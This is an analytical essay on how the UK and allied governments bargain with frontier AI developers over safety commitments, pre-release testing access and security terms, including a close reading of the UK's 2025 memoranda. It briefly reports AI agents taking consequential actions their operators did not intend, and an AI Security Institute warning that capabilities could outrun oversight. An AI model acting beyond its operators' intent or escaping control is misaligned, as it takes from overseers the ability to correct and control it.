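# Can the UK, the EU and allied governments win safety terms from frontier AI developers?

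## What governments want from AI developers and what they can offer

Frontier AI developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments buy their products for uses that range from drafting letters to finding security flaws in government computer systems, but they also worry about what the products can do. Since 2025 the UK, several EU bodies and a number of allied governments have addressed both interests together by signing memoranda with the companies, buying from them and negotiating for access to models before release. It is unclear how much these dealings have improved safety, and how far they simply exchange market access for investment.

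Most of these governments are smaller buyers, meaning their purchases make up a small part of a developer's revenue. They are also not the home government, the one with legal authority over a developer's headquarters, which for most frontier developers is the US government. (Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American.) British MPs pointed out in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that firms based in the US and China build most of the leading models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. This slightly understates what governments can do, since a country can regulate what foreign companies sell on its territory, as the EU does. But the EU has much less control over what happens inside a laboratory in San Francisco before anything goes on sale.

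### What the companies sell

A government can buy a frontier model in roughly four ways. The simplest is a licence, where a department pays per employee for a chat assistant much like the public version. A department can also pay by volume to have its own software send text to the model through an API, a connection between computer programs. In cloud resale, Amazon, Microsoft or Google offers the model inside a cloud service the department already uses. In a custom project, the developer's staff help an agency build something for a particular job.

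The route affects what a buyer can ask for. Under cloud resale, the department's contract is normally with the cloud company, so the department gets the benefit of the developer's promises only if the cloud company passes them on. Under any of the routes, liability tends to shift to the customer. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), MPs and peers complain that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to those who deploy their systems. A ministry that provides a chatbot for benefit claimants is one such deployer. It also doesn't usually receive the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so the model stays on someone else's servers and the supplier can switch it off.

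### What a government may seek

The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) gives the UK government's working definition of AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. It adds that people still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. Governments have nonetheless become more anxious. In September 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) about incidents that summer in which AI agents, working unsupervised for hours or days, took consequential actions their operators had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models with developers' consent, had all reported such cases.

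A government may want a safety commitment, which is a developer's promise about how it will build, test, restrict or release a model. For example, a company could promise not to release a model whose risks it can't control. Narayan asked companies for this in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), saying "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". So far this is only a minister's request, and it becomes a commitment when a company agrees to it.

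A government may also want testing access, which means permission to examine a model and the technical means to do it. For example, a developer might give AISI's staff a working version of a model a few weeks before launch so they can see whether it will help with a cyberattack. Testing by an outside body before release is called pre-deployment testing.

Security terms protect data, systems and model weights from theft, intrusion or foreign legal orders. They are the most familiar of the three to public-sector software buyers. A health service, for example, might require its supplier to keep patient records in domestic data centres and to tell it if a foreign court demands them.

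These aims differ in who benefits. Security terms protect the buyer's own data and systems, so the buyer has a strong reason to use its bargaining power on them. If a developer holds back a dangerous model, everybody gains, including governments that gave nothing in return. A smaller buyer will therefore probably push harder for security terms than for safety commitments, and hope that a larger government secures those commitments. Testing access is in between, because the government that runs the tests learns the most from them, but all the developer's customers benefit when it fixes a flaw the tests found.

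### What it can give in return

A government can most obviously offer revenue from sales, though a smaller buyer can offer only a modest amount. It can also provide land, planning permission and a grid connection for data centres. It holds data, such as health and tax records, that companies would find useful. It can let companies name it as a partner, which those selling to banks and hospitals may value.

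Testing is partly a service that governments offer developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Developers would otherwise have to find these themselves or learn of them from an attacker. A company that lets AISI test its models may therefore be accepting free expert help as much as granting a favour.

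Governments can also offer light regulation. The UK's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC in December 2026 that a UK AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). On this view, Britain keeps its access partly by going without a law. It's not clear how much this helps. In September 2026, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the White House asked the frontier labs to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It took 17 days to restore access. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so staying unregulated didn't protect its testing access. Reynolds may still be right about commercial products, which companies can launch late in a country whose rules they dislike.

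### Four instruments

A term agreed between a government and a developer can take several legal forms, which differ in whom they bind and what happens after a breach.

A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a signed statement of shared intent. The memoranda between governments and AI developers create no legal obligation. A company that ignores one will annoy ministers and may get some bad press.

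A purchase contract binds the supplier and the buyer. If the supplier breaks a term, the buyer can withhold payment, claim damages or terminate, depending on what the contract provides. A department with five thousand chatbot licences has rights concerning that service, but it would struggle to get the supplier to accept a term about a model that has not yet been trained. Other departments and members of the public normally cannot enforce the contract on the department's behalf.

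Under a certification rule, an authority sets a standard, and public bodies may buy, or must prefer, products that meet it. The rule binds only companies that want the certificate. A company that fails, or never applies, loses only that part of the market, so the rule's force depends on how much that market is worth.

A statute binds every company within its scope, willing or not, and a regulator can enforce it with fines or orders. The EU's AI Act is such a law, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces its rules on general-purpose models. The UK has nothing comparable for frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of any power to obtain models for testing, require incident reports or halt a deployment.

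### From Bletchley to the AI Security Institute

British policy has relied on voluntary promises from the start. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. The UK set up the AI Safety Institute to do the testing. The government's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, describes a wide range of risks, including threats to international security and the concentration of "unaccountable power into the hands of a few".

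Doubts about the Bletchley pledge arose within months. Computer Weekly reported that the Commons science and technology committee was concerned by Politico reports that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release testing. The committee could not point to a breach, because the developers were under no obligation to the institute.

The next pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was more specific. Sixteen companies signed it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable, how it would assess its models against that level, and what it would do as a model approached it. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The frameworks were due by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies set their own thresholds,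 and the commitments included no penalty for exceeding them.

For a time the UK seemed likely to turn such promises into law. The Labour government elected in 2024 told MPs that it would consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models and would give the institute a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Outside groups disagreed about what that footing should be. The campaign group ControlAI wanted the institute to become a regulator with power to enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* favoured a narrow bill building on the voluntary commitments, and argued that making the institute a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. The central question is whether companies show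 more to a tester that can't punish them. They may well do so while relations are good, but a tester without powers can do little if relations worsen.

Neither side got its bill. On 13 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and on the same day announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, and that it had gained a team on criminal misuse working with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that security had been the focus from the start. Meyer also thought the institute had dropped the danger of AI escaping human control, but the institute later raised that danger in a letter that the prime minister read to MPs in November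 2026. The letter, transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), said the institute believed, with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them. Nothing published at the time shows that the renaming and the Anthropic agreement were part of a trade, though their shared date invites the suspicion.

Ministers have since expressed a wish to legislate in some speeches but not in others. Narayan said in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". On the same day, the AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which states that it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

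### Who speaks for the UK in December 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and, within days, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had included AISI. Responsibility for the institute passed to the Cabinet Office under its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), specifically to a new unit called the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses the AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) names Narayan as the taskforce's leader, with a seat at Cabinet, and Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, as its chair.

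AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the November letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung, who was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until September, became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute has over 100 technical staff.

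Other departments handle other parts of the relationship with developers. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes how Reynolds's business department took on AI adoption in the economy and frontier technologies, while Lisa Nandy's culture department got the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services. Ball doubted that the minister nominally in charge of AI would oversee much of this day to day. The split matters for bargaining because a government that wanted to make a large purchase or a data centre site conditional on a safety term would need the people who test models, court investors and run digital services to insist on it together. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, that could in principle make them do so (*Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). In the same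 announcement, Burnham asked the companies to be transparent but did not require it.

### Three tests for any term

Announcements of partnerships with AI companies tend to be warm and vague, so it helps to put the same questions to each one.

A published text of a safety term at least establishes who promised what. If outsiders have only a minister's account of what a company agreed to, they can't check whether it is accurate, and the company can later give a different account.

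Whether a safety term can be enforced depends on who could act on a breach, and with what effect. The clearest British example is the interruption to AISI's access in the autumn. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI had no legal power to require submission either time.

The hardest question to answer is whether the developer would have done the same thing without the deal, because nobody can observe that case. There is usually some indirect evidence, such as what the company was doing before it signed, what it gives to governments that offered nothing, and whether the term requires it to give anything up.

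The Seoul commitments are public and in writing, but no one can enforce them. Whether they changed what a company did depends on the company. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one days before the summit, so the central promise required little new from them. Meta and Amazon published theirs only in February 2025, the month of the deadline. The pledge probably did affect those two, even if it changed only when they published.

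## Where a smaller government's bargaining power comes from

A frontier AI developer can refuse a government's request for a safety term. How the government can respond depends largely on its outside option, which is what it would get without a deal. A ministry that could move to a rival's model next month can hold out for better terms. But if its staff already rely on a single product, it can't hold out for long, and its supplier probably knows that.

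The Pentagon had a good alternative to Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic would not let the US military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI instead (Chatham House, *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance*, 2026). A government that wants more restrictions than its supplier does, rather than fewer as the Pentagon did, will probably find rival developers less eager for its business.

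### Splitting the gains from a deal

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out how two parties might divide the gains from an agreement. In the general version that economists now use, the government's payoff is

d_G + b(S − d_G − d_D)

Here S is the combined value of the deal to both parties, in money. The government's outside option is d_G, and the developer's is d_D. The bracket is the surplus, the extra value that exists only if they agree. The government's relative bargaining strength, b, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets its share of the surplus. The developer gets d_D plus the rest of the surplus. If the surplus is negative, no split leaves both better off, so they walk away.

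The formula comes from choosing the government's payoff, x, to make (x − d_G)^b × (S − x − d_D)^(1 − b) as large as possible. Here x − d_G is the government's gain over its outside option and S − x − d_D is the developer's, so the product is zero if either party gains nothing. Nash's original version gave both parties equal strength, so b was one half.

Suppose a deal for AI services is worth £100 million to the government and the developer together. Without it, the government would use a weaker model and get £20 million of value, and the developer would sell the same computing power to other customers for a gain of £30 million. The deal's surplus is the remaining £50 million. If b, the government's share of the surplus, is 0.4, the government ends up with 20 + 0.4 × 50 = £40 million and the developer with £60 million.

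If the government found a better substitute and raised its own outside option by £10 million, its payoff would rise to £46 million. If it instead made refusal £10 million worse for the developer, its payoff would rise only to £44 million. In general, each pound added to d_G raises the government's payoff by £(1 − b), and each pound taken off d_D raises it by £b. So the weaker a government's bargaining strength, the more it should invest in alternatives and the less in threats. With b at 0.1, a pound added to d_G raises the government's payoff nine times as much as a pound taken off d_D.

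Bargaining strength covers whatever else affects how the two sides split the gains from a deal, such as patience. A minister who needs a signing ceremony before a summit has little bargaining strength, because they can't wait long for better terms.

The formula leaves out two important factors. First, the US government can change what a deal is worth, or forbid it, without being a party to it. Second, the parties may not keep their agreement, since a memorandum doesn't oblige them to. A government that relies on a memorandum therefore needs to keep its leverage after signing, because the developer can reconsider each promise when it comes due.

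### How much a government's custom is worth

Purchasing is the easiest source of bargaining power to measure, though only roughly. *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026) counts £1.18 billion of AI contracts awarded by British public bodies in 2025, and between £1.5 billion and £1.6 billion in 2026 up to October. These figures overstate what frontier developers earn, because they record the value of contracts at award rather than annual spending, and because the tracker finds contracts by searching for AI-related keywords. The ten largest suppliers it lists since 2018 include the accounting firm KPMG, the construction company Hochtief, and Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not in the top ten.

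If the UK government spent an illustrative £100 million a year with Anthropic, it would be paying $32.5 million a quarter, at an assumed $1.30 to the pound. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), so the government's share would be 0.19%. Even if the whole £1.59 billion had gone to Anthropic within a single year, it would have been only about 3% of the company's revenue at that quarter's rate.

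Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, puts OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026 at about $40 billion. A £100 million contract would be 0.3% of that, a slightly larger share than at Anthropic. Actual contracts can be far smaller. Contracts Finder (2026), the government's database of contract awards, lists a five-month contract to provide AI coding assistants to several public organisations for £3.3 million, which is roughly what Anthropic takes in every half hour.

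The British government probably has somewhat more influence than these percentages suggest, because government contracts tend to last and the sales staff responsible for the British account will care about it more than the company as a whole does. Still, to keep 0.2% of its revenue, a developer might well change where it stores that one customer's data, but it seems very unlikely to change how it trains a model for everyone.

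### What else a government could withhold

Researchers call countries in this position middle powers, usually meaning advanced economies other than the US and China. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), published by the think tank Chatham House, gives a long list of what they might trade. The bargaining power each item provides depends partly on how much withholding it would hurt the government itself, since developers will not believe a threat that mainly hurts whoever makes it.

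**Market regulation** lets a government close its whole market, including private customers, to models that break its rules. This puts far more revenue at stake than public purchasing does. If it does so, its own companies lose products that their foreign competitors keep, and the US government may retaliate.

People also disagree about whether one market's rules change what a developer builds. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two views. One is that a developer can train a single model and supply risk assessments only where the law demands them, so strict rules in one place don't spread. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and customising a model for each market would cost too much, so the code becomes the standard everywhere. The second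 argument seems right for safeguards added during training, but it is weaker for filters that a company can switch on country by country.

A developer may also decide that a market isn't worth the trouble of following its rules. Anton Leicht, who studies the politics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that the size of the European economy long compelled technology companies to accept the costs of its rules, but that this has recently begun to change.

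**Testing expertise.** AISI could stop testing for a developer that breaks its promises. The developer would then lose a tester that can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and hacking, which private evaluators lack. But the government would lose its own view of what the model can do, probably just when relations were bad and it most wanted to know. Offering this expertise is therefore a much better way to get developers to cooperate than threatening to withdraw it.

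**Energy and sites.** The Chatham House paper suggests that energy may be middle powers' greatest potential source of leverage, because by 2030 it could plausibly be the main limit on AI development, even in the US. The Gulf states have cheap fuel, while Canada, Sweden and Finland have cool climates that reduce the power data centres need. Britain is less well placed because its industrial electricity is among the most expensive in the developed world.

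A government can withhold planning permission or a grid connection, but it then loses the investment and the jobs. Before construction the developer can usually go elsewhere, so the government can't ask for much. It can ask for more once the developer has spent billions on a building it can't move. Economists who study mining and oil call this pattern the obsolescing bargain. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. A country that hosts a company's data centre can shut it down if the company stops supplying the country with its latest model. Leicht thinks allied countries hosting 10% of the world's capacity for running models could cause price spikes elsewhere by turning that capacity off, and compares them to oil exporters with single-digit percentage shares of world supply.

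Threatening to shut down a data centre is one of the few ways a government could make a company keep a promise after signing. But a government that carried out the threat would struggle to attract another data centre. Leicht mostly has in mind a government using the threat to defend its access to models. Shutting down a data centre over a late safety report would look disproportionate, so the company would expect the government to back down.

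**Public data.** The National Health Service holds records on tens of millions of people, which could be useful for training and testing medical AI. The government can withhold them by not signing an agreement, but it would give up some medical research and perhaps better products. It loses bargaining power once it shares the records, because it can't take back the benefit after a company has a copy or has trained a model on them. It keeps more control if the company has to work on the records inside a system that the health service runs. Patients may also object to the government bargaining with their records. It isn't clear how much frontier developers want the records, since British health data would improve a general-purpose model less than a specialised medical one.

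**Talent.** London has many AI researchers, largely because DeepMind grew up there before Google bought it in 2014. NDTV, citing Bloomberg, reported that large technology companies had leased over a million square feet in the city since the start of 2025. A government could refuse visas to a developer's staff, but that would drive away the people it wants. It would be more sensible to offer faster visas in exchange for safety terms, though this gives the government no bargaining power if every company gets them anyway.

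**Public endorsement.** Ministers can decline to appear at a launch or to call a company a partner. Refusing costs almost no money, but it is politically hard because ministers like announcing investments. Endorsement is probably worth most to a company with a damaged reputation, or to one trying to sell to cautious public bodies for the first time. A government can also embarrass a developer by publicly reporting a broken promise, provided the promise was in writing.

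**Supply-chain chokepoints.** The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. If the Dutch government refused to license exports, chipmakers could not expand, and after some delay AI developers would run short of computing power. Of the options here, this one could do the most damage. But the Netherlands would wreck one of its most valuable companies and anger the US, which already has some control over the machines because they contain American parts. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal".

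Governments could use chokepoints more gently. Leicht suggests that they give developers they cooperate with preferential access to equipment, and Chatham House recommends trading specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models. Britain's closest equivalent to ASML is probably the chip designer Arm, but Arm has a Japanese majority owner and is listed in New York.

In most of these cases the government would hurt itself by withholding what it has, often quickly and visibly. What it could withhold with the least harm to itself, such as endorsement, also matters least to the developer. This suggests that smaller governments will do better by offering things than by threatening to remove them, though an offer can win only terms that the developer doesn't mind much.

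### Britain's offer to Anthropic

Britain had an unusual chance to make such an offer in spring 2026. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the US government designated it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors. A judge temporarily blocked the designation. On 5 April, *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says* (Shah, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that British officials were trying to persuade Anthropic to expand in the UK. Their proposals ranged from a larger London office to a dual stock listing, which would let investors trade its shares in London as well as New York. The office of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, supported the effort, and officials planned to present the proposals to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in late May.

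Anthropic announced the same month that it was taking London office space for 800 people, four times its staff there, according to Eastern Eye. Britain's efforts to attract the company may have helped. But OpenAI, which had no quarrel with the Pentagon, had announced a London office for more than 500 people days earlier, so the city evidently appeals to these companies even without an offer of help.

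Leicht argues that some Europeans' hopes of moving Anthropic out of the US were never realistic, because a frontier developer depends on computing power and investors. Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's AI chips coming into use at a single American project, while all the EU's public supercomputers together had about 57,000 AI chips. If the company had tried to leave, Washington could have used export controls to cut it off from American data centres. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and could raise far more money in New York than in London. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* takes the same view and compares such a move to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing that it was moving to Canada.

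This limits what any ally can offer. Actually escaping American jurisdiction would have been worth a great deal to Anthropic that spring, and Britain might have asked for a lot in return, but an office and a second listing are worth far less.

The dispute made Anthropic's outside option worse for a time, which under the bargaining formula should have improved the terms Britain could get. Yet going by the reported proposals, the government tried to use this leverage only to attract investment, including jobs and a stock listing. Officials may have asked for safety terms in private, or thought it unnecessary because Anthropic already let AISI test its models.

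### Optimists and sceptics about middle powers

The optimists think that countries without frontier developers can gain real influence if they organise. The Chatham House paper gives the most practical version of this argument, with four strategies that fit the bargaining formula fairly well. A country can hedge by buying from several suppliers and requiring their systems to work together, which improves its outside option. It can specialise in something AI companies need, so that they lose more by refusing a deal. It can pool its money and rules with other countries, which has a similar effect. Or it can align itself closely with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates did when it offered capital and energy and gained access to American models. Aligning can bring good terms at first but leaves the country exposed if the superpower changes its mind.

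Other optimists suggest different ways to gain leverage. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that "swing states" gain it by dealing with both superpowers and committing to neither. This doesn't help Britain much, because its intelligence and defence ties to the US are so close. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, favours small groups of countries with complementary strengths, and Brookings proposes that countries make binding agreements to buy from one another in areas such as transport and health care. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, go further and propose that these countries build advanced AI together. A competitive model of their own would give them a much better alternative to a deal with existing developers. Leicht regards such a project as a last resort,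 and its cost was estimated at about $500 billion in an interview with Tom Reed.

Leicht, the leading sceptic, argues that when a foreign rule becomes a real burden, a developer can enlist the US administration against it. He says technology rules used to spread from Europe partly because officials negotiated them quietly and companies had adapted before senior politicians noticed, but AI is now politically prominent and Washington watches who regulates its companies. He adds that leverage is scarce, so a government that uses it to make AI safer for the world has less left for its own economy and defences. He would rather these governments prepared for misuse and job losses at home. He and Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, also argue in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that middle powers can compete and even lead in adopting frontier AI. As for threats, he told Axios, for *The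 hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), that no other country is close enough to the US in data centres or chip production to give the Trump administration second thoughts.

The two camps agree more than they first appear to. Leicht thinks bottlenecks and hosting data centres give countries leverage, and Chatham House accepts that dependence on American or Chinese technology is unavoidable. Both mainly want countries to use their leverage to secure access to models and a share of the growth. They disagree more sharply over whether a middle power should try to change how American companies develop AI. Leicht's argument about retaliation is hard to answer when a government attempts this. The argument is much weaker against a government that wants its own data protected or asks to test a model before using it, since few people in Washington would object if, for example, a British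 hospital insisted on a security audit.

Leicht also advises middle powers to negotiate early because terms will get worse as AI becomes more important, and the revenue figures support this. Nolan puts Anthropic's quarterly revenue a year earlier at $1.4 billion. At that rate, the illustrative £100 million a year would have been 2.3% of the company's revenue, twelve times its share in 2026.

### Which terms should be easiest to win

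The formula also suggests which terms a smaller government can expect to get. Suppose a safety term is worth v to the government and costs the developer c. Including it adds v − c to the total value of the deal, so both sides can gain whenever v is larger than c. In the earlier example, where the government keeps 40% of the surplus, a term worth £10 million to the government that costs the developer £2 million adds £8 million to the surplus. The government gives the developer £6.8 million of the term's value, through a higher price or some other concession, and keeps £3.2 million. A government with less bargaining power would have to give up more for the same term, but could still expect to get it because v is larger than c.

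Developers should therefore readily accept terms that require little of them and improve their reputation. Letting a respected government body test a model for two weeks within the existing launch schedule takes some staff time, and the company can tell customers about the test. The reputational benefit may outweigh the staff time, making c negative. The company would then probably agree with nothing in return, so its agreement is little evidence of the government's bargaining power.

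Delaying a release could cost a developer more than losing a British customer. Anthropic earned about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would raise that by 5%, a month's delay would cost about $280 million in revenue, over twice what the illustrative British customer pays in a year. The company would also give its rivals a month to catch up.

A smaller government would also have little reason to cover that cost. Suppose the month's delay would prevent $5 billion of expected harm worldwide. Britain, with about 3% of the world economy, might avoid $150 million of it. That is less than the $280 million cost, so Britain and the developer would not agree on a delay, even though the world would be far better off with one. Several governments acting together could weigh a larger share of the benefit against the cost.

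Security terms should fall in between. They can require expensive engineering, but a developer can spread the cost over every customer who wants the same protection.

The prediction should allow for what each developer cares about. Anthropic gave up Pentagon business to keep two restrictions on how the military could use Claude, so it doesn't decide everything by revenue. A government that asked it to keep those restrictions would have succeeded without offering anything in return.

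Schwab and colleagues' survey of twenty jurisdictions fits the prediction. Only 22% of the provisions they found are in binding law, and only the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. These governments have mostly built ways to observe models, and almost none of their evaluation bodies has the power to act on what it finds. That could be because developers and the US government would resist anything stronger, or because governments never asked. A better test would be a case in which a developer wanted to release a model but agreed to postpone it at a smaller government's request.

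## What the UK memoranda say

None of Britain's memoranda with AI companies contains a promise to postpone a release. Each is a page or two long, and they mostly concern investment, research and AI in public services. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which handled AI policy until Burnham abolished it, signed four in 2025 with companies that build large language models.

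Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, signed the earliest memorandum, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), with Amodei on 13 February. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), with a much smaller Canadian developer, followed on 16 June, and its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed on 21 July. The longest is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 11 December. Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, signed it with Demis Hassabis, then the company's chief executive.

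### Who promised what

No one can enforce these memoranda in court, so their verbs are the best evidence of how much each party meant to commit to. In the table, "firm" means that a company will do or provide a particular thing, "soft" means that it will explore, seek or collaborate, and "optional" means that something may happen.

| | Anthropic (13 Feb 2025) | Cohere (16 June 2025) | OpenAI (21 July 2025) | Google DeepMind (11 Dec 2025) |
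|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-sector adoption | Soft: "collaborating to explore" AI tools for government services online | Soft: "will partner to explore" tools for civil servants. Optional: pilots across departments | Soft: "will collaborate to identify" uses. Optional: projects in justice and education | Soft: "will explore" a Gemini for Government offer; "will seek to develop" a Gemini for England's curriculum. Optional: "may offer" engineers |
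| Infrastructure and investment | Soft: intends to explore supply chains and future infrastructure | Nothing specific | Soft: "will work with DSIT to identify potential routes". Optional: data centre sites | Soft: "will work together to support" automated laboratories |
| Research access | Soft: intends to explore scientific uses and sharing data on how people use AI | Firm: "will provide" research fellows with its latest models | Optional: "may also explore" research facilities | Firm: scientists "will receive priority access" to its scientific tools |
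| AISI cooperation | Firm: "will continue" existing research | Optional: "may include exploring" research | Soft: "will collaborate" on understanding and reducing risks. Optional: a new information-sharing programme | Firm: "priority technical access" to frontier models. Soft: "will deepen" exchange of information |
| Defence | Nothing | Soft: "will work together to exchange good practice". Optional: training and policy advice | Optional: one of several possible areas | Nothing on defence. Soft: "explore" national cyber resilience |
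| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |
| Legal status | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding, no financial commitments |

Only four of the developers' commitments are firm, and none seems to demand much of them. Cohere gives its models to researchers who may later become customers, and Google DeepMind does much the same for scientists. Anthropic promises to continue research it was already doing. Google DeepMind's promise to AISI is the most interesting of the four, but it also builds on existing cooperation.

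OpenAI's memorandum covers the most ground but is the vaguest. Its infrastructure work with DSIT "may include exploring" participation in AI Growth Zones, which are areas where the government speeds up planning and power connections for data centres. OpenAI could honour that without holding a single meeting. Cohere's defence section is odd because the company might help with "informing the development of policy positions", which means a supplier could advise the government on policy for the kind of product it sells.

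The memoranda also record very little exchange between the government and the companies. No company names a sum it will invest, and the government does not commit to buying anything. If officials and companies traded market access for investment, the memoranda do not record it.

Later memoranda follow the same form. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), with a synthetic-voice company, ends with the same two-sentence disclaimer as the Cohere memorandum.

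### What Google DeepMind added

Of the four companies' memoranda, only Google DeepMind's expressly gives AISI access to frontier models. It calls this "priority technical access", but neither party defined the phrase. It could mean a login to a finished product the day before launch, or several weeks with a version whose safety filters the company has switched off. Testers need such a version to see what a model could do if misused. "Priority" means that AISI gets access before some others, but it doesn't set a date. The phrase appears in a sentence about joint research, and none of the four memoranda uses the word "testing".

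Google DeepMind had already let AISI test its models for two years. In a company post, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) date that work to the institute's foundation in November 2023 and announce a second memorandum, directly between Google DeepMind and AISI. It covers shared access to the company's models and data, joint publications, and research on subjects such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes the same agreement more briefly. Neither post includes the agreement itself, so outsiders can't tell whether it defines access any better.

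It is also unclear whether AISI gets access before or after the US government. *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Google agreed to give the US Commerce Department's testing centre early access to its models, under an agreement expressly about assessing them before public release. A developer with enough time can easily serve both testers. But if Washington insists on going first, as Politico reported that it did in September 2026, the word "priority" does not give AISI a definite place in the order.

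The 36-month term runs until about December 2028, which gives officials a date on which to ask for a better agreement. They have no such date with the other three developers. The term does little to hold the company to the agreement, which is voluntary, because the company can stop cooperating earlier.

The memorandum is with Google LLC of Mountain View, California, rather than a British subsidiary, though this probably makes little difference because no court will enforce its promises. It also records Google DeepMind's commitment to the "goals and implementation" of the US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal, which the two governments signed in September 2025, after the other three memoranda. Those goals include cooperation between AISI and its American counterpart. They also include promoting exports of chips, data centres and models, as the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between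 the Government of the United States of America* sets out, so Google's commitment was partly to support its own sales.

### The Google Cloud agreement

Kyle announced another agreement with Google on 9 July 2025, this time with its cloud computing business. The UK government's *New Google partnership will help rid taxpayer of ‘ball and chain’* describes help for public bodies moving off old computer systems, and a programme that "will aim" to train up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030. Google Cloud would also explore building a single platform for monitoring cyberattacks across government. The announcement doesn't mention AISI or testing access.

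The government does not appear to have published the agreement itself. A document presumably exists, because Kyle (2025), in *Peter Kyle’s speech at Google Cloud Summit London*, praised Google's foresight "in signing this key agreement". But Google Cloud's *New Google Partnership Will Help Rid Taxpayer of Ball and Chain* (2025) only repeats the government's press release. When the technology news site The Stack asked officials what the partnership was, a spokesperson said it contained no specific commercial agreement. A member of the House of Lords asked that July about public transparency and how the government would report to Parliament. The minister's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), cites data protection rules and existing committees but does not include the agreement's text.

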